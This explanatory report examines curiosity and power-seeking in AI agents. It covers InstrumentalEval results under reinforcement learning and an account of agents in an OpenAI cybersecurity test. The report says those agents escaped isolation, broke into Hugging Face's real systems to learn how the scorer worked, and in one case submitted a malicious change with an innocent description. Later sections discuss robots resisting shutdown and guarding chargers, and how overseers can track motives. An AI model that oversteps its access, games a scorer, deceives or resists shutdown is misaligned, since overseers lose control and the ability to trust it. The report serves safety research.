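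The agents had been told to explore, so their behavior would look a lot like curiosity even if they were only following instructions. The system prompt described each model as an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator confirmed that it was there to explore without guidance. Separating curiosity from instruction-following would require repeating the runs with a prompt that doesn't mention exploration, and ideally with another that explicitly allows the agent to do nothing.

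The agents also had only a notebook and an operator to write to, so they had little to investigate besides ideas and themselves, and hardly any opportunity to acquire resources. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have sought power.

Each model behaved consistently across runs, but three runs are very few. Szeider also set the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their choice of words is, between 0 and 0.2. Repeated runs tend to begin alike at such low settings, so three matching runs are weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they seem. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and model design rather than self-awareness. All six models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

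Molinaro and colleagues' potion game (2026) suggests that a model that explores readily when told to may not explore when it has to choose its own goals.

### Tests for power-seeking

*InstrumentalEval* (He et al., 2025) is the best-known test of instrumental convergence in language models. Its 76 tasks give a model scenarios in which it might pursue goals such as preserving itself or acquiring resources. The tasks fall into six groups: avoiding shutdown, hacking, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and strategic deception. A second language model grades the responses against a rubric.

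Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to ask whether reinforcement learning makes a model more power-seeking. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released versions from many points in training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 versions on the same tasks, with the same system prompt, and had GPT-4o grade the responses. These are some of the results:

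| Version | Responses graded as instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose by 21 percentage points and then fell below its starting level. Thirteen of those points came before reinforcement learning began. Preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters also show a fall, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

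The smaller model's overall fall in instrumental responses is probably not just chance. Between the imitation stage and the final release, the model stopped giving an instrumental response on 13 tasks and started giving one on three. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues report slightly different p-values across the paper, but all are below 0.05.

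The peak is less certain. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 69% on average, but on only 55% at step 200. Two graders who each labelled 46% of responses at random would agree about half the time. Agreement was 88% for the final release.

The length limit could also have lowered the rate without any change in what the model tends to do. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' 3B model, so some late versions may have reached the limit before proposing any action.

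Alparslan and colleagues also checked the effect of wording. They labelled each prompt by whether it used overtly harmful language, appealed to a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together, these three features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Harmful language had a small effect in the versions they report, with no consistent direction. When they removed a pattern in the scores linked to harmful wording, the difference between the imitation stage and the final release did not change.

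Every version answered the same prompts, so wording could have produced the rise and fall only if the model's sensitivity to wording changed during training. But the 15% doesn't show how much rewording one task would change the response, because the labels are used to compare different tasks, which also differ in what they ask. A more direct test would give the model each scenario in several wordings and keep everything else the same.

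Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning narrows a model's behaviour to whatever helps it pass a specific check. A model that solves one self-contained maths problem at a time gains little from staying in operation or acquiring resources, so the argument for instrumental convergence gives little reason to expect power-seeking from such training. Agents that work for days on one goal could be different, so the final 11.8% doesn't prove that reinforcement learning makes models less inclined to seek power.

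A high score also doesn't show that a model wants power. Alparslan and colleagues point out that the test detects instrumental reasoning in a response, not a lasting goal inside the model. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) examines behaviour more directly by testing when agents complete a task by taking shortcuts that violate important user instructions. These shortcuts include resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. Because they help with the task, an agent that takes one is showing power-seeking as a means, and other tests would be needed to detect a drive for power.

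### Curiosity or a better score?

An incident in July 2026 gave much richer evidence of what agents do when they have tools, time and a goal. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test that required agents to break into practice software, some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially reported that they did this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

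The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

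METR had AI models label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
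| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

The agents had a practical reason to look for information about the scorer, because they thought they still needed it to pass. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check their method and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers straight away.

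Some of their decisions also fit this explanation better than curiosity. One agent had prepared a way to find out more about the scorer but removed it shortly before submitting its work. It reasoned that the existing evidence was already strong enough and that continuing might spoil its own result. An agent driven only by curiosity would have had no reason to protect its result. Another agent, which had coordinated much of the cheating research, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no link to the software it had to break into. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

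Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the results. One of them still had a large budget for further work but reasoned that its own chances of passing were already close to zero. Its choice is hard to explain as an attempt to maximise its own score, but it doesn't require curiosity, because the information was meant to help other agents pass.

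Some evidence suggests a broader interest. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting to share. One agent's reasoning mentioned the "intellectual value" of a piece of work. The 44 agents labelled as exploring opportunistically could also have had this broader interest. But only three agents lacked the label for interest in the scorer, so most of the 44 must have had that label too. Exploring widely is also a sensible strategy for an agent that doesn't know where the useful information is.

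The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are probably the closest thing here to the power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Access to more computers would help with almost any version of the task, so it is a good example of an instrumental goal. The agents' interest in such access doesn't show that they would want it if they had no use for it.

All these numbers depend on AI models' interpretations of other models' reasoning, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, estimates that the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a footnote about an agent that submitted a malicious change with an innocent description.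 The model that summarised the agent's transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only agents that joined when the attack was already attracting hundreds of others. The agents that started the attack could have had different reasons. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out what caused it to act.

METR couldn't run the main model involved, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could tell similar agents exactly how the scorer works and change nothing else. Agents driven only by a passing score should then submit the answers they have. If agents kept investigating after they had passed, that would be much better evidence of curiosity.

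## Does knowing the type of a motive help people oversee an agent's goals?

Knowing the type of a motive probably helps, because it suggests what overseers should record and gives them a prediction they can check. But an agent may learn a different motive from the one its designers built in, and many useful limits on an agent work whether or not anyone knows why it acts.

The question matters most for robots that choose their own goals in places their designers never saw. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, warn that such a robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. They propose a detailed framework, since revised, for organising a robot's motives around what people want from it.

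### Purposes, needs, missions and goals

A *purpose* is what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, whatever the setting. "Sort the fruit into different containers" is a purpose, and so is "do not hurt people". A *goal* is the specific form a purpose takes in a particular setting. In one kitchen, sorting the fruit might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

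The robot has purposes too, and the framework sorts them by origin:

- Designers build in *needs* before the robot goes into use. A need can be explicit, such as keeping the battery charged, or implicit in a reflex that avoids obstacles.
- The robot acquires *missions* later. It can learn one from a user's instructions or demonstrations, or create one itself to serve a need or mission it already has.

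Baldassarre and colleagues also sort purposes by function. *Extrinsic* purposes involve changing something in the outside world, such as how tidy a room is or whether a child is having fun. *Homeostatic* needs involve keeping the robot's battery, wheels and gripper in working order. The framework counts these as extrinsic, which fits Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. *Intrinsic* purposes lead the robot to gain knowledge and skills.

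The framework describes intrinsic purposes as drives to learn, so a drive for control does not clearly fit any of its types. An overseer who looked only for those types could miss such a drive. The framework does cover power-seeking as a means to something else. For example, a robot that keeps a door open so it can reach its charger has created a mission that serves a need.

### When a robot's goal matches a user's

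Let G_user be the set of states of the world that a user would recognise as fulfilling her purpose, and G_robot the set that the robot would recognise as fulfilling its own. The two are aligned if

G_user = G_robot

Baldassarre and colleagues call this *triangular alignment*, since two different minds' goals have to meet at the same states of the world.

Suppose a user wants a robot to put a toy away in its box. The robot's camera looks straight down and can't distinguish a toy inside the open box from a toy on the closed lid. The robot's set of goal states, G_robot, therefore includes both, while the user's set, G_user, includes only the toy inside the box. The robot is misaligned even if it understood her words perfectly, and fixing this requires a better view rather than a better motive.

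The condition depends on what the user can observe. If a vase breaks behind the sofa where she can't see it, the room looks the same to her. Both states then count as fulfilling her purpose, so the robot can be perfectly aligned by this definition and still leave the damage behind. The condition also compares end states, not how the robot reaches them. The framework allows for purposes with negative value, such as "do not break things", but these help only if the robot can recognise what it should avoid.

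Knowing the type of purpose helps an overseer choose the right test. With an extrinsic purpose, the user is satisfied if the robot can reliably reach at least one suitable state. With an intrinsic purpose, she wants it to master as many suitable states as possible, because she will choose among them later. For example, a robot might manage four acceptable arrangements of fruit 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% of the time. If the required success rate is 80%, it meets the extrinsic standard. But for an intrinsic purpose, the framework's objective is to maximise average competence, which here is only 45%.

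### Choosing between purposes

Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem of combining autonomy with alignment into four parts:

- *Arbitration* decides which purpose to pursue when several compete.
- *Human–robot alignment* makes the robot's purposes correspond to people's.
- *Goal grounding* finds the states that fulfil a purpose in a particular setting.
- *Competence acquisition* is learning to reach those states.

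The simplest form of arbitration is a strict ranking, in which safety always comes before sorting fruit. A more flexible robot gives each purpose i a priority πᵢ and a utility uᵢ, which measures how well a situation serves that purpose. If it can serve several purposes at once, it maximises the weighted sum

U = Σ πᵢ · uᵢ

If the agent has to choose one purpose, it can pick purpose i with a probability proportional to exp(β · πᵢ · uᵢ), where a larger β makes the choice less random. With β = 1, it picks a purpose whose score (πᵢ · uᵢ) is 5 over one whose score is 4 about 73% of the time.

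Baldassarre and colleagues recommend settling conflicts between purposes by changing their priorities rather than their utilities. Utilities rank the outcomes within one purpose, such as a well-sorted bowl of fruit over a badly sorted one, and changing the priorities preserves that ranking.

### A flat battery and a sleeping person

To illustrate arbitration, they describe a hypothetical scenario in which a robot needs energy and has a mission to visit a person during the day.

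At first, the mission has a priority of 10 and charging has 2, so the robot visits the person whenever it can and risks running out of power. At night, visits have no value, so the robot goes to charge. On one trip it passes a sleeping person and may disturb her. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. Now the robot visits by day, charges when its battery is low, and keeps away from people at night.

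Some made-up utilities show why this works. Suppose a visit is worth 1, and charging is worth from 0 with a full battery to 4 with a nearly empty one. Under the original priorities, a visit scores 10 and charging scores at most 8, so the robot never charges by day. Under the new ones, a visit scores 5, and the robot charges once charging is worth more than 2.5.

But if charging were never worth more than 1, it would score at most 2 and the robot would still run its battery flat. The user therefore has to know the utilities as well as the priorities. The penalty for night visits also depends on the priority, since a mission with a priority of zero can't penalise anything. (Baldassarre and colleagues give the mission's original night-time priority as 10 in one place and 0 in another.)

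The scenario is a reasonable argument for keeping motives separate. The robot's battery may go flat because the mission outranks charging, because a curiosity drive keeps the robot in front of a television, or because the robot hasn't learned the way to the charger. Lowering the mission's priority helps only in the first case, and a record of how much each motive contributed would show whether that was the cause.

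Such a record also has to cover changes the robot makes itself. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) let a real Baxter robot adjust the weights on its own drives while it assembled parts. Its drives for assembly, a supervisor's approval and energy all started with a weight of 0.5. Every 500 steps, the robot could try new weights and keep them if they worked better. Halfway through 40 trials, the robot also had to start showing the parts to the supervisor, and it adapted its weights.

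Romero and colleagues conclude that the order of the weights matters, not their absolute size. But the drives they studied were either satisfied or not. When utilities vary by degree, as in the battery example, the size of the gap between the weights matters too.

If a robot can reorder its drives, a priority of 5 is only a starting point. The robot might put a supervisor's approval below assembly if that satisfied more of its drives overall, so designers should fix the rank of any safety need. An overseer also has to know what each drive measures. The Baxter robot's "energy" drive, for example, depended on a light sensor, because the robot relied on cameras and couldn't work well in the dark.

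### Turning a request into a formula

Users don't normally state what they want as priorities and utilities. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to translate:

1. A model discusses the request with the user until she confirms that it has understood her purpose.
2. A model breaks the purpose down into missions and gives each one a weight.
3. Another model writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that is zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it.

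For a request to arrange apples by colour, the drive for putting the red apple on the right of the table was

max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's sideways position. An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and an apple anywhere beyond 0.5 gives zero.

They tested the system on 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks. Discussion brought the system's descriptions much closer to the intended purpose. It took three rounds on average with a picture of the desired result, and 4.5 with text alone. The final step, generating the drives, was less reliable and failed in six of the 15 cases where the task was to stack cylinders by size.

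Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when a purpose was clear, but they often produced different ones, some of them invalid, when it was ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest that the robot could treat disagreement between runs as a reason to ask the user again.

The user approves the wording of her purpose but doesn't check the formulas. In the study, an expert did that. The check matters because a formula can have a loophole that the wording doesn't. The apple formula, at least in the simplified form printed in the paper, depends only on sideways position, so an apple that rolled off the right-hand edge of the table would satisfy it. A person who reads the formula can notice this, but the same flaw would be much harder to find in a network that turns camera images directly into movements.

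### A record, a limit and a warning sign for each motive

The table extends this idea to the motives that researchers build into agents. Its suggestions are inferences from how each reward works, not experimental results.

| Motive | What to record | A limit that fits | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Visits, bonuses and changes the robot can't undo | A decaying bonus, and no access to fragile things | Much of the bonus comes from damage |
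| Surprise | Prediction error at each source over time | A cap on the reward from any one source | High reward but no fall in error |
| Learning progress | Average error in each activity | A minimum number of attempts before progress counts | Reward from switching between activities |
| Competence | Proposed goals, success rates and the cost of failures | A bounded set of goals, with human review of risky ones | Practice shifts to goals where failure does harm |
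| Empowerment | What the robot can control, and what people nearby can | A cap on rewarded control, and restricted access | The robot keeps gaining control after its task, or people lose theirs |
| Merrick's power motive | The payoff of each goal and who set it | Human approval for changes in payoffs | The robot gains at other agents' expense |
| Homeostatic need | Battery level, wear and use of the charger | A lower priority than commands to stop | The robot keeps people away from its charger or off switch |

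Some of these limits are weaker than they look. A decaying novelty bonus discourages a robot from breaking things repeatedly, but the bonus is largest the first time something breaks, so the robot also needs to stay away from fragile objects.

A cap on surprise rewards has a different drawback. If a robot earns 0.25 points each time it looks at a coin-flip screen, a cap of five points stops the reward after 20 looks. The same cap could also stop the reward for studying something difficult that the robot would eventually have learned to predict.

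With empowerment, a designer could reward only the first two bits. A robot that can already reach four rooms would then get nothing extra for reaching a fifth. But it would lose both bits if it were switched off, so it would still have a reason to resist. It might also have a reason to gain spare options, because if people sometimes close doors, a robot that can reach eight rooms is less likely to drop below four. The designer would therefore also need to limit the robot's access, for example by not giving it the keys.

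Bounded goals are the closest to what researchers have tried. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) gave a simulated robot arm a purpose such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model picked out the relevant objects from a list of those in view. The robot's reward gave equal weight to novelty, being within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and lifting it at least five centimetres.

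The robot did better on tasks with the relevant cube than robots that explored without a purpose. It learned to pick up the cube and put it in a box, which the others hadn't begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on unrelated tasks. Most conditions had only three training runs.

This directs exploration without restricting it. Lifting the blue cube earns the robot two points plus any reward for novelty, while playing with the red cube earns only the novelty reward. The robot has more incentive to choose the blue cube, but it can still touch the red one. If the red object were a medicine bottle, a designer would want to prevent the robot from touching it at all.

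*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that chooses its own tasks when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy then allows only inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible local maintenance. The agent can't publish anything, make payments or make destructive changes to the system. These limits apply to the agent's actions, so they work even if no one knows its motives.

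None of these studies measured whether people oversee an agent better when they know the types of its motives. Cartoni and colleagues tested what a robot learned, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the translation of requests. Researchers could test the question directly by showing two groups of overseers the same recordings of robots with known faults. One group would see each robot's total reward, and the other would see the reward from each motive. If knowing the types helps, the second group should find more faults without raising more false alarms.

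### Reviewing the goals an agent proposes

An agent that generates its own goals can quickly produce more than anyone could check. If a robot proposes 300 goals a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviewer needs ten hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents' actions and recommends asking for human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. If 5% of the robot's goals required a human decision under these criteria, the review would take half an hour.

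The type of motive is a poor basis for choosing that 5%. A curious robot can propose stacking foam blocks or opening the medicine cabinet, and only the second needs a person's attention. The possible consequences of a goal are a better basis, but the reviewer should still see which motive produced it, because a proposal to get a spare key raises different questions if it serves a task than if it only increases the robot's control.

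The same recommendations allow designers to relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Knowing the type of a motive could matter more in that decision. A thousand safe attempts at stacking blocks are weak evidence of how the robot will behave when it first seeks access to another room, so keeping separate track records for different motives and places would be sensible.

Reviewers also get tired, and according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), too many approval requests, or requests under time pressure, can lower the quality of review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds the risk of automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, and treats the quality of oversight as something to measure. One could measure it by slipping 20 plainly unacceptable goals into a month of proposals and counting how many a reviewer approves. Six approvals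 would be a miss rate of 30%.

Software can remove some bad proposals beforehand. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planning agent with an estimator that rejects faulty targets, including ones the agent wrongly believes it can reach. But a reachable target, such as opening the medicine cabinet, may still be unsafe.

The reviewer also needs to see any irreversible steps in the robot's plan, because a robot can cause harm while pursuing a harmless goal.

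### One action, several motives

It would be easier to use types if each action had one motive. Suppose a robot that is tidying a room can either continue or go through a door, with these weighted rewards:

| Source of reward | Go through the door | Continue tidying |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Novelty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The robot goes through the door. It would have kept tidying without the novelty reward, when the totals would be 0.8 for leaving and 1.1 for tidying, or without the empowerment reward, when they would be 0.7 and 0.9. It left because of both motives, so a report that it was "curious" would omit the empowerment motive.

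Here the separate entries are more useful than any single label because they show that reducing either reward would keep the robot in the room. But designers have to keep the entries separate from the start, since an agent that learns only from the total has no record of the individual rewards.

Labels are even less reliable when someone has to infer them from an agent's writing, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

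### When the agent learns a different motive

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but goes to the wrong place. *CoinRun* (2023) defines it using two reward functions, the intended objective R, which the designers used in training, and the behavioural objective R′, which the agent appears to maximise. In training, maximising either leads to the same behaviour, but in the new situation the agent keeps maximising R′ and earns little reward under R.

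A robot trained with a novelty reward in a building where new objects were always behind closed doors may learn to value opening doors. An overseer who knows only its designed motive would call it curious and expect it to lose interest in a house it knows well.

That expectation makes the label useful, even though the label is wrong. After 400 visits to a room, the novelty bonus is down to 0.05. If the robot still gives up a task reward of 0.5 to open the door, the bonus is too small to explain its choice, and the overseer has good evidence that the robot learned something else. Without a record of the bonus, the same behaviour would look like ordinary curiosity.

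The evidence may come too late, though. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. Making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

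It is better to separate the two objectives during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by training on situations with high *regret*, the difference between the best reward an agent could have got and the reward it did get. In the original building, a robot that values opening doors has zero regret, because doors lead to new objects. In a building where the new objects are on open shelves and the closed rooms are empty, it might get a reward of 0 when it could have got 1. Training on high-regret situations would therefore use the second building. The paper reports that this approach reduces goal misgeneralisation, though it may still occur.

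Knowing the designed motive can suggest which situations to include. For novelty, a designer might include situations where new things don't coincide with doors or breakages. For empowerment, it might be useful to include situations where having control doesn't coincide with having keys. For a drive like the Baxter robot's, the useful situations might be those where a supervisor's real satisfaction doesn't match the gesture that signals it.

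### Means that look like drives

A robot that carries laundry between rooms may prop doors open and hold on to keys, much as a robot rewarded for empowerment would. Limiting its access to keys works whichever motive the robot has, but reducing its empowerment reward works only if it has one.

In the purpose framework, a robot can create one mission to serve another. If the architecture recorded that link, an overseer could see that "keep the hall door open" served "deliver the laundry". If the robot kept pursuing the door mission after the laundry was done, the overseer would know that the record was wrong or that the robot's motive had changed.

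This depends on the agent having explicit missions. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues object to using large models as end-to-end robot controllers, partly because these models have no explicit motivational structure.

Even when a robot has explicit missions, it can be hard to tell from its behaviour whether it is meeting a built-in need or doing something as a means to a mission. It may guard its charger because its designer gave it a need for energy, or because its mission would fail without power. An overseer could test this by switching off the energy need in a safe area. If the robot guards the charger just as firmly, the mission is probably the reason, and lowering the priority of charging won't solve the problem.
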